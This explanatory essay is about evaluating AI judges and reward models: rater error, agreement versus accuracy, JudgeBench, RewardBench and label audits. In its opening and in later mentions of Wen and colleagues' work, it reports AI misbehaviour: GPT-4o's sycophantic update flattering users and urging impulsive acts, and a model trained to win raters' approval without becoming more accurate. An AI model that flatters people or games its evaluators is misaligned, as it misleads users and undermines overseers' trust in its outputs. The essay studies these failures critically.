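Two events in 2025 showed what can happen when companies rely on user approval. The first involved GPT-4o, the model OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

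The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the launch process measured it.

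OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said it will block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI wrote this account of its own mistake within days, so its view of the causes is provisional. The approval that misled the company came from a small group of users in a trial. User feedback then helped expose the problem, as one of the signals OpenAI monitored over the weekend after the launch.

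The other event took place on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the site for an "experimental chat version", in launch text that Willison reproduces in *Llama 4*. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released a different version to the public. AINews reported that several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outperformed the public version once LMArena had scored it.

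LMArena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 of the votes, with the answers people had compared. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental.

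The two versions may have differed in more than style, so the drop in rank doesn't measure how much emoticons affected the votes. It also doesn't show that voters chose false answers, since some may have just enjoyed a livelier chat. But a reader who took second place as a sign of general ability would have misjudged the model they could download.

### What time, expertise and tools can fix

Lack of time is the best-documented cause of rater error. Hosking and colleagues paid raters £0.60 to check two texts for seven kinds of error. The median rater earned more than £13 an hour, and so spent less than three minutes on both texts. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through about a fifth of an average passage in the time allowed. The answer key for that task came from people who read without a time limit, so the raters' error rate measures how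 often hurried readers disagree with unhurried ones. With more time, many of the raters should agree with the key.

Time helps less if people spend it on the wrong check. The student programmers put more effort into the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes, because the programs could pass the kind of simple test they wrote. The full set of tests would have been a better tool, since it would have caught every program that counted as wrong. Another tool, a detector that reads a model's internal activity, had been almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' model.

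Many questions require access to sources. In the experiment by Chandna and colleagues, restoring the full stories with the other changes held fixed raised accuracy from near chance to 72%. The graders were reward models, and the model being trained also got the stories back, so the figure can't be applied directly to people. Access also doesn't help raters who don't use it. The raters who missed most of the factual errors in assertive texts had Google and Wikipedia available and were told to consult them.

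The evidence on expertise is thin, and none of these experiments isolates its effect. The researchers who labelled texts for Hosking and colleagues found far more errors than the crowd did, but they also took more care and had a stronger reason to look. Their texts included how-to guides and product descriptions, which seldom need a specialist to check. Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill. At OpenAI, experienced testers felt a vague unease about something that ordinary users in the trial had not noticed. Expertise must matter more where a layperson couldn't follow the evidence even with plenty of time, as in much of medicine or law.

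A taste for confidence or flattery is harder to remove, because a rater can know that two answers are equally accurate and still prefer the warmer one. Adding more raters cancels out individual mistakes but leaves any bias they share, and model judges may share it too. Changing the task is more promising. When Hosking and colleagues had raters look for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked those errors more closely than the scores of raters who hadn't looked for them first. Hiding the model's name should also limit the influence of its reputation. Both changes produce a somewhat different kind of approval from the one users give in ordinary life, and people's preferences can be unstable in any case.

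### What raters do well

Raters are much more dependable when the fault is visible in the text. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.94 on whether an answer was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. The raters almost always noticed when a text answered the wrong request. Raters also did reasonably well on harder material when the model had not been trained to win their approval. The student programmers judged 69% of the original model's programs correctly in ten minutes each. When Wen and colleagues instead trained a model on the full set of tests, the students' confidence became a better guide to whether its programs worked. Complaints can also be informative. Despite its trouble with thumbs-up ratings, OpenAI still says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

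## What does an agreement score say about accuracy?

Suppose raters are right on 80% of the items in a validation set, and a judge agrees with them on 85%. The judge could be much less accurate than the raters or much more accurate, depending on how often each is right when they disagree.

### Accuracy and disagreement

The arithmetic applies to verdicts that are simply right or wrong, such as which answer to the disease question is correct. Let h be the share of items on which the rater is right, j the share on which the judge is right, and d the share on which they disagree. With only two possible verdicts, a judge and a rater who agree are both right or both wrong, so neither gains on the other. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If the judge is right in a share w of the disagreements, then

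j − h = dw − d(1 − w) = d(2w − 1).

The agreement rate equals 1 − d, so d can be calculated from it, but h and w cannot. An evaluator can learn h only by checking the raters, and w only by reviewing the disputed items.

With h = 0.80 and 85% agreement, d is 0.15, and the judge's accuracy depends entirely on w.

| Share of disagreements in which the judge is right (w) | Judge's accuracy (j) | Items on which both are wrong |
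|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 75% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 2/3 | 85% | 10% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |

The last column never reaches zero because these raters are wrong on 20 items in every 100, so a judge that disagrees with them on only 15 must repeat at least five of their mistakes. Whenever a judge agrees with raters more often than the raters are correct, some of that agreement is on wrong answers.

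A perfect judge would agree with these raters 80% of the time. If a developer then tuned it to match every one of their labels, its agreement would rise to 100% and its accuracy would fall to 80%.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly notes that if an evaluator treats the rater's label as the truth, a judge's separate error rates on good and bad answers describe its agreement with the rater. To correct those rates, the evaluator needs the rater's own error rates and must assume how the rater's errors relate to the judge's.

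### Rankings of judges

Suppose a judge is 95% accurate and its errors are independent of the raters' errors. It agrees with the raters when both are right (0.95 × 0.80) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.20), so it agrees with them 77% of the time. The judge in the first row of the table is 65% accurate but agrees with the raters 85% of the time. Ranking the two by agreement would put the less accurate judge first.

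This reversal happens because the two judges share the raters' mistakes to different degrees. If every judge made independent errors, the agreement rate would be

agreement = (1 − h) + j(2h − 1),

which is 0.20 + 0.60j for these raters. More accurate judges would then agree more, although ten points of accuracy would add only six points of agreement. If raters are wrong more often than right, the relationship reverses. On Wen and colleagues' reading task, raters were right about only 41.5% of the answers from the model trained on the task-specific reward. Measured against those verdicts, a more accurate judge with independent errors would agree less.

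The ranking of real judges changes when the reference labels change. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on human votes from MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, 350 items labeled for objective correctness. The table shows four of the judges, with ties left out.

| Judge | Agreement with MT-Bench votes | Agreement with JudgeBench labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
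| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 86.8% |

Ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 was 17th on MT-Bench and 5th on JudgeBench. The judges' agreement with the MT-Bench votes ranged only from 78.8% to 85.1%, compared with 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench. Because the two benchmarks contain different questions, the change in order reflects the tasks as well as the kind of label. Separating the two effects would require votes and correctness labels for the same items.

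Two judges with the same agreement rate can also differ in which items they get wrong. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that all picked the human raters' winner in exactly 60% of comparisons. Some made most of their errors on pairs of similar quality, and others on pairs far apart in quality. The rankings built from the judges' choices matched the human ranking much less closely when most of the errors were on pairs far apart in quality.

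### When agreement tracks accuracy

Agreement is a good guide to accuracy when raters are nearly always right. A judge's accuracy differs from its agreement rate only because of the items raters get wrong. On those items, a correct answer raises the judge's accuracy relative to its agreement rate, and repeating the raters' mistake lowers it. The difference can't exceed the raters' error rate, 1 − h. If raters are right 99% of the time, a judge with 85% agreement must be between 84% and 86% accurate.

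One judge's agreement score can be higher than its accuracy while another's is lower, so a lead in agreement guarantees a lead in accuracy only when it is more than twice the raters' error rate. That threshold is two points when raters are 99% accurate, but 40 points when they are 80% accurate, and few serious candidates differ by that much.

Agreement can also be used to identify judges that are far less accurate than the raters. If raters are 80% accurate, a judge that agrees with them half the time can be at most 70% accurate. Any judge below 60% agreement must be less accurate than the raters. This is why a small sample of ordinary labels was enough to reject the one-billion-parameter Llama in *Judge's Verdict*.

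Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, looked for conditions under which agreement alone could prove that a model is better than its raters. They show that the agreement rate is a lower bound on the model's accuracy if, on the items where the reference label is wrong, the model gives the correct label more often than the same wrong one. With two possible verdicts, the model has to be right on more than half of those items.

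Xu and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the raters' average accuracy. If one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, and there are many raters, the limit is about the square root of the average agreement between pairs of them. Pairs of MT-Bench raters agreed 81% of the time on the first questions, excluding ties. If those votes had a correct answer, the limit would be about 90%. A model whose agreement with the pooled labels exceeded the limit would be more accurate than the average rater. They concluded that some models for classifying sentiment and for deciding whether one sentence follows from another had probably exceeded the limit for their task.

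The proof is sound, but the condition on the model is hard to check without knowing the right answers to the items raters got wrong. The researchers tested their assumptions on artificial tasks where rules determined the right answers. A judge fine-tuned on raters' votes is unlikely to meet the condition because its training rewards it for repeating their mistakes, so its agreement rate could overstate its accuracy.

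### How far surface features go

A judge can also agree with raters without assessing the answers, if the raters' votes correlate with something easier to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested how well three predictors could predict labels from simple features of the text. The first used only the length of each answer, the second used ten features, such as the amount of punctuation and the frequency of digits and hedging words, and the third used short runs of characters. The researchers fitted each predictor to part of a label set and tested it on the rest.

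The best result using surface features on MT-Bench matched 67.4% of the human votes on 2,575 pairs, where guessing would match 50%. GPT-4 matched 85% in Zheng and colleagues' comparison. Surface features therefore achieve about half of GPT-4's improvement over guessing, although the two figures come from somewhat different selections of pairs.

How well surface features predict a benchmark's labels depends on its design. On RewardBench, a test for reward models, they predicted 62.4% of the labels. Chen and colleagues say its builders had tried to remove the advantage of length by keeping the preferred answer no longer than the rejected one. But this favored shorter answers, and simply choosing the shorter one was right on 59.7% of pairs. On RM-Bench, whose builders deliberately wrote the answers in three different styles, surface features predicted only 54.7% of the labels.

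A longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for, so the MT-Bench result doesn't prove that voters preferred length itself. The researchers say they can't tell how far the votes reflect such a preference. Runs of up to five characters also include many short words, so the third predictor used some information about content. The patterns were partly specific to each dataset. In the two cases where the researchers could test a predictor on a different label set, its kappa was only 0.157 and 0.109, compared with 0.348 for the MT-Bench result.

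An evaluator should still compare a judge's agreement on MT-Bench with 67%, as well as with the 50% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues use "validation power" to mean the gap between the best surface-only predictor and the human ceiling on a label set. If it is close to zero, even a very high agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge can assess the answers.

### A test with two kinds of edit

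A more direct way to examine a judge is to edit a text and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers have often made edits that should not matter, such as changes in formatting, and counted how many verdicts changed anyway. A judge could pass such a test by never changing its verdict at all. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two things:

- **Invariance (S)** is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict.
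- **Sensitivity (R)** is the share of edits that change the right verdict after which the judge changes its own.

A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance score of S = 1 and a sensitivity score of R = 0. One that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither score limits the other, so a judge with high invariance may have high or low sensitivity.

The researchers applied the test to scientific overclaiming, which is when a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose a study found that a method may improve forecasts in one river basin. An edit can widen the claim to all basins, or strengthen it by deleting "may". Either edit makes a justified sentence unjustified. The harmless edits changed the formatting, clause order or formality.

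One model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that each edit changed only what it was meant to. Three people then compared both versions of each sentence with the evidence and decided whether either claimed too much. They didn't know which version was the original. The researchers kept 246 edits that changed which verdict was correct and 96 harmless ones.

Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences. The researchers set each judge's cut-off for a changed verdict so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. On average, the judges were very stable (S = 0.945), but they missed about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdicts (R = 0.319). R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

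All seven judges responded more often to a wider claim (0.383 on average) than to a stronger one (0.262). Deleting a hedge changed their verdicts only 21% of the time. Raters in Hosking and colleagues' study also marked fewer errors in assertive texts, so judges and raters may both be too lenient toward unwarranted confidence, which agreement between them would hide.

These figures cover a narrow range of errors and models. A judge that misses a deleted "may" in a scientific claim might still catch a wrong sum. Most of the seven judges were small or inexpensive models, and none was a leading model of 2026. R also depends on the cut-off, because a judge that must keep its grades steady on harmless edits is less able to react to small but important ones. Some judges may have detected changes that their grades were too coarse to show. By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 often changed its grade when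 the item had not changed, repeating its own grade only 41% of the time.

The invariance score, S, also doesn't cover padding, one of the best-known ways to influence a judge. The researchers dropped both kinds of edit that made sentences longer, because the three people didn't agree reliably enough about whether those edits were harmless.

### Rare bad items

As in the earlier kappa example, a judge can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the bad ones. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this when they used models to check grammar benchmarks. Each item is a minimal pair, which is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, one meant to be acceptable and the other not. Benchmark builders often ask native speakers to confirm these labels, but using a model would be cheaper.

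The English benchmark, BLiMP, came with judgments from about 20 crowd workers on each of 348 sentence pairs. For 19 pairs, at most half the workers chose the sentence the builders had labelled acceptable. Tang and Qu asked Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna to choose the more natural sentence in every pair. They compared the choices of each model, and of small panels of crowd workers, with those of the remaining workers.

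| Who checked the pairs | Agreement with the majority of the remaining workers | Share of rejected labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five workers | 93.4% | 44% |
| Each model alone | 93.7% to 95.3% | 9% to 20% |

Every model had a higher agreement rate than a panel of five people. Yet a program that always accepted the builders' label would agree with the full set of workers on 329 of the 348 pairs, or 94.5%, and catch none of the rejected labels. All the models accepted the builders' label for one pair, which marked "James is pleasant to flee from" as acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" as unacceptable. The workers split evenly on that pair.

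A single worker was a poor checker too. The others had rejected only 16% of the pairs that one worker flagged, compared with 21% to 36% for the models. When Tang and Qu instead asked the models to rate each sentence separately, the models caught 38% to 52% of the rejected labels but flagged many more good pairs. On a score that combines misses and false alarms, the best model method did slightly better than one worker and worse than three, though the comparison with three was inconclusive because there were only 19 rejected labels.

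The gap between models and people in detecting rejected labels was smaller in other languages. On 1,693 pairs in Quebec French, the models caught 38% to 46% of the 112 rejected labels when choosing between sentences, compared with 50% for one speaker. On 756 Dutch pairs, they caught 15% to 43%, compared with 49% for one rater per sentence. A rejected label isn't necessarily wrong, because speakers may differ in dialect or find both sentences acceptable. The study measured how well models find labels that people reject, and a model could reasonably miss these by following the textbook rule.

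The models' false alarms tended to fall on pairs that other models got wrong. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models on the English and French benchmarks and looked at pairs whose labels people supported. The ten models scored 18.9 points lower on the pairs that Gemini's ratings had flagged than on those they had accepted. Deleting all the flagged pairs raised the ten models' scores by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random made no difference. The models also scored 13.7 points lower on pairs flagged by a single person, so general difficulty explains part of the gap. But a builder who let a model clean the benchmark would delete many valid items that the tested models got wrong. The Dutch data showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

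Separate error rates for good and bad items reveal this kind of weakness. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. The judge was wrong on only 4.7% of the points overall, but it accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

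### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, a framework from fields such as psychology and education, distinguishes validity from reliability. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that a measurement is valid when its scores accurately reflect the concept it is meant to measure, and reliable when repeating it gives stable results. Random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. A judge that chose the 90% answer to the disease question every time would be perfectly reliable on that question, but its verdicts would not be a valid measure of correctness.

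In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each scored 300 answers three times on a 100-point scale. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers, respectively, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores of nine people. Those people agreed closely with one another, so noise in the human scores is unlikely to explain the low correlations. Both judges are small and old by 2026 standards, and the example shows only that a judge can score consistently without matching human scores closely.

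Stable judges can also have an obvious bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for reliability on repeated tests, but repeating a test in the same order can't reveal a preference for one position. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%.

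Some reliability statistics may reflect the answers being judged more than the judge's accuracy. Zhu calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient for how consistently the points on a checklist separate stronger answers from weaker ones. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free verdicts. The close match was partly luck, because random errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47. But in simulations with the error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

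Agreement with raters is a different kind of evidence, known in measurement theory as convergent validity. The idea is that a new measure is probably valid if it correlates with an established measure of the same concept. Chehbouni and colleagues object that this works only if the established measure is itself valid, and that researchers often assume this of human judgments without checking. The assumption is reasonable for approval, but for correctness an evaluator needs evidence that the raters are right (h in the formula).

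The two measures must also concern the same concept. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a collection of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. Its annotators received a definition of fluency, looked at five summaries together and rated them from 1 to 5. Of three later studies that used model judges, one used the same definition but added an irrelevant reference to "disfluency", one used its own definition, and one gave none. Their rating scales ranged from three points to a hundred. The judge's scores in any of these studies might correlate well with the human ratings without measuring fluency as the annotators were asked to rate it.

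## Can judges be scored directly against correctness?

An evaluator who doubts the raters can leave them out and test a judge on questions with known answers, such as exam questions with answer keys or programming contest problems with tests. The judge sees a right answer and a wrong one, and its score is the share of pairs in which it picks the right one. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* this way because they expected crowd raters to make mistakes on hard problems and to favour answers that are longer or sound more plausible.

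### How JudgeBench works

Tan and colleagues started with hard questions that a program can mark, and turned them into pairs of answers:

1. Sample several answers to each question from one strong model, GPT-4o.
2. Mark every answer with the program, and drop the question if all its answers are right or all are wrong.
3. Have a second model, GPT-4o mini, mark the answers again without regard to format, and drop any answer on which it disagrees with the program.
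4. Pair a right answer with a wrong one.
5. Show the pair to the judge twice, swapping the order the second time.
6. Give the judge the point if it picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. Any other result is an error, including a verdict that changes with the order.

Suppose GPT-4o answered the disease question ten times, giving 8.3% six times and 90% four times. The question would stay in, and the judge would have to choose between an answer of 8.3% and one of 90%.

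Both answers come from the same model so that their style is similar. If a strong model wrote the correct answer and a weak one wrote the wrong answer, a judge could succeed just by recognizing the stronger model's writing. The second marking removes another shortcut. A program that looks for the solution in a fixed format can mark a correct answer wrong because it is laid out differently, and a judge could then be scored as correct for rejecting that answer based on its odd layout.

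The finished benchmark has 350 pairs.

| Category | Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro, college-level multiple choice with up to ten options | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench, logic puzzles and similar problems | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench, competition problems | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench, programming contests | 42 |

This strict scoring rule changes what a score of 50% means. A judge that always picks the first answer scores zero, and one that flips a coin for every verdict scores 25%, because it has to be right in both orders. A guessing judge scores 50% only if it keeps its first guess when the order changes. Tan and colleagues nevertheless treat 50% as the score for random guessing, and so report that most of the fine-tuned judges they tested did worse than chance. The weakest, PandaLM, scored 13%. Inconsistent verdicts could explain much of these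 low scores.

The rule also helps reward models, which score each answer separately, so their verdicts can't depend on the order of the answers. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 40.9% as a prompted judge. The researchers conclude that developers can train a weak model to specialize in checking a stronger one. That may be true, but the comparison overstates the benefit of training, since only the prompted judge could lose points for inconsistency.

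### From near chance to above 90%

In 2024, GPT-4o scored 50.9% on JudgeBench with a plain prompt and 56.6% with a prompt that made it write its own answer first. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on the same 350 JudgeBench pairs and on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, an older test that covers chat, safety and reasoning. One was JEV, a commercial service that returns a verdict and a probability but writes no reasoning.

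| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 87.4% |
| JEV | 92.5% | 78.6% |
| Skywork V2 8B (reward model) | 94.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 64.0% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues counted a single verdict per pair. The difference matters little for the best judges. GPT-6 changed its verdict on only 0.9% of pairs when the researchers reversed the order of the answers, so the original rule would lower its score by about a point at most. JEV was right in both orders on 74.0% of pairs, almost five points below its score in the table. GPT-4.1 mini chose the first answer in both orders on 83 pairs and the second in both orders on 16, and the original rule would count all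 99 as errors.

The eight judges' scores are within about five points of one another on RewardBench but spread across 29 points on JudgeBench. Skywork's small reward model is a far worse judge than GPT-6 on hard questions with a right answer, which an evaluator who looked only at RewardBench could miss. Bad labels don't explain the gap between JEV and GPT-6, since human reviewers mostly sided with GPT-6 when the two disagreed.

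A score of 93% still has limited meaning, because the wrong answers were written by GPT-4o in 2024. Tan and colleagues tested how much it matters which model wrote the answers by building another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o's score also fell somewhat, to 53.9%, but Claude's fell far more. GPT-6 did well on both sets, scoring 94.7% on a sample of 170 Claude pairs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also a 2024 model.

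Judges in 2026 usually grade much stronger models, whose mistakes may be harder to find. An evaluator could rerun the procedure with a current model, but would need harder questions, because step 2 discards every question the model always gets right. New pairs would also reduce the risk that a judge has seen the test in training, since the JudgeBench pairs have been public since 2024.

Tan and colleagues also compared judging with solving by giving models the original questions without any answers to choose from. The overall scores were close. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. The gaps were larger within some categories. Claude solved 88.1% of the coding problems but judged only 64.3% of the coding pairs correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 37.5% of the mathematics problems but judged 64.3% of those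 pairs correctly. Guessing produces different scores on the two tasks, so small gaps mean little. But the overall pattern suggests that a judge's score on JudgeBench depends heavily on whether it could have answered the questions itself.

JEV was about a point behind GPT-6 when it could compare an answer with evidence in the prompt (87.3% against 88.4%). It was much further behind on JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, where a judge has to work out the solution (68.4% against 95.9%).

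### Instructions first, then correctness, then style

Tan and colleagues justify their labels by ranking three criteria. An answer should first follow the instructions, then be correct, and only then appeal to people in its style. A lower criterion counts only if the answers are equal on the higher ones. In their example, the question is "What is the capital of Spain?" The wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than the true statement "1+1=2" because it at least tries to answer the question. If both answers try, the correct one is better, however well the other is written.

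The first step is too strict as stated. Suppose a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a medicine "in one sentence". One answer gives the right dose in two sentences, and another gives twice the safe dose in one. Only the dangerous answer follows the instructions fully, so it ranks higher. The capital-of-Spain example supports a weaker principle, that an answer has to address the question before its truth can count in its favour. Li and colleagues' own prompt lists factual correctness first and instruction following third. JudgeBench can't settle which order is better, because its marking program only passes or fails an answer, and an answer may fail either for a factual error or for not following instructions.

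Giving correctness absolute priority works well when an answer has a single result that is either right or wrong, but less well for long answers. A ten-page guide to Madrid with one wrong opening time is less accurate than three correct lines about the city, but most visitors would be better off with the guide. Under this ordering, a judge can't weigh a small mistake against a large gain in usefulness. It is also unclear where completeness or a clear explanation belongs, unless these count as style.

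Putting correctness before style is the easiest part to defend, and researchers can test whether judges do it. RM-Bench has answers in three styles, one concise and two more elaborate, so it can pair a plain right answer with an elaborate wrong one. Li and colleagues ran three judges on 500 of its prompts.

| Judge | Both answers in the same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 90.1% |
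| JEV | 85.4% | 76.6% |
| Skywork V2 8B | 87.3% | 70.6% |

Presenting the wrong answer better barely affects GPT-6, but Skywork loses almost 17 points. JudgeBench would miss most of this weakness because it is designed to keep the two answers similar in style. To test whether a judge puts correctness before style, an evaluator needs pairs of answers in which the two conflict.

### Which scores predict later votes?

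Training and evaluating a chatbot for every candidate reward model would be very expensive. Developers therefore want a cheap test that predicts how a chatbot trained on a reward model's scores would perform, and they have to choose whether to base it on votes or answer keys. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark with both kinds of label, called Preference Proxy Evaluations, and checked its predictions.

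The human part contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, with answers from 20 chatbots and votes from 6,120 people. A reward model's accuracy is the share of votes it matches, leaving out ties. GPT-4o, the best single model judge tested, matched only 67.7% of individual votes.

The correctness part uses 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and instructions that a program can check. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers from one of four models and marked them automatically. They paired right answers with wrong ones and tested whether a reward model scored the right answer higher. A baseline that rewards length was right on only 46% of these pairs, so longer answers were not more likely to be correct.

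To see which scores matter in practice, Frick and colleagues trained nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a different reward model. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the answer a reward model scored highest became the "chosen" answer, and the researchers picked the "rejected" answer at random from that model's ranking. They trained the chatbot on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They then put the nine versions and three unmodified Llama models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where people cast 12,190 votes.

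The table shows how often each reward model chose correct answers and how voters rated the chatbot trained on its choices. The original chatbot was rated 1178.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness pairs | Rating of the trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 1176 |
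| Skywork Gemma 2 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 4 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best. The correlation reached 0.77, and rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the prompt categories where a reward model did worst. They suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. Average accuracy on the correctness pairs also predicted the ratings well, but less strongly. For example, InternLM2 20B was better than its 7B relative at recognizing right answers, but voters preferred the chatbot trained with the 7B model.

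Some reward models ranked the 20 original chatbots much as voters did, but this agreement had almost no relation to how well a reward model worked in training. Training depends on choices between individual answers, and a reward model can make many bad choices while still ranking the chatbots well overall. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the later ratings, at least among these nine reward models, most of which the researchers had picked for their high RewardBench scores.

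The study can't show which test leads to more truthful chatbots, because it used votes as the outcome. The best predictor was accuracy on one set of Chatbot Arena votes, the outcome was another set of votes from the same site, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts also came from there. Accuracy on votes could therefore be expected to do well. A developer who wants a more truthful chatbot would need an experiment that marks the trained chatbots' answers against a key. Votes and correctness can differ, as they did when Wen and colleagues' reading model gained approval without becoming more accurate.

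When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for the style of the answers, the predictions from human votes became slightly less accurate, while those from the correctness pairs did not change. Some of the votes' advantage may have come from predicting stylistic preferences. The evidence is weak either way, because with only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. All nine experiments also used the same small chatbot and training method.

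### Mixed scores in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 combines different standards in one test. Answers in mathematics can be checked against a key, while the safety category depends on someone's judgment about which requests a chatbot should refuse. Other categories cover factuality, focus and precise instruction following. Each prompt has one preferred answer and three rejected ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time.

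Li and colleagues took 20 prompts from each of these five categories and found scores of 79% for Skywork's reward model, 75% for GPT-6 and 73% for JEV. They left out a sixth category, Ties, because their judges could return only one label. With 100 prompts, each score is uncertain by about nine points either way, so the order may be due to chance, but Skywork's 22-point deficit on JudgeBench has clearly disappeared. An average over such categories depends on how many prompts each one contributes, so an evaluator who cares about correctness should look at the mathematics and factuality scores separately.

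### Errors in the answer key

Scoring judges against an answer key removes the raters' verdicts from the test, but people or programs had to produce the key. In HaluEval, another benchmark in the study by Li and colleagues, a judge reads a question, some evidence and an answer, then decides whether the evidence supports the answer. GPT-6 scored 88.4% on 3,000 of these items, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement.

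The researchers then audited 240 items. A team member who couldn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts reviewed every item that JEV or GPT-6 had supposedly got wrong. A language model did a second review, and an author decided the cases where the two reviews differed. Both judges had disagreed with the benchmark's label on 26 items, and the reviewers sided with the judges on 24 of them. In 23 cases, the benchmark had labelled an answer as hallucinated although the evidence supported it.

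| Labels for the 240 items | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.5% | 86.7% |
| Corrected | 95.8% | 98.3% |

The corrections removed most of the apparent errors and changed which judge came first. The corrected key may still contain mistakes, because the reviewers looked mainly at disputed items and checked only a small sample of the rest. They could have missed wrong labels that both judges accepted. The reviewers also belonged to the research team. Still, the audit gives reason to distrust the last few points on a benchmark, because mistakes in the key make up a growing share of judges' apparent errors as the judges improve.

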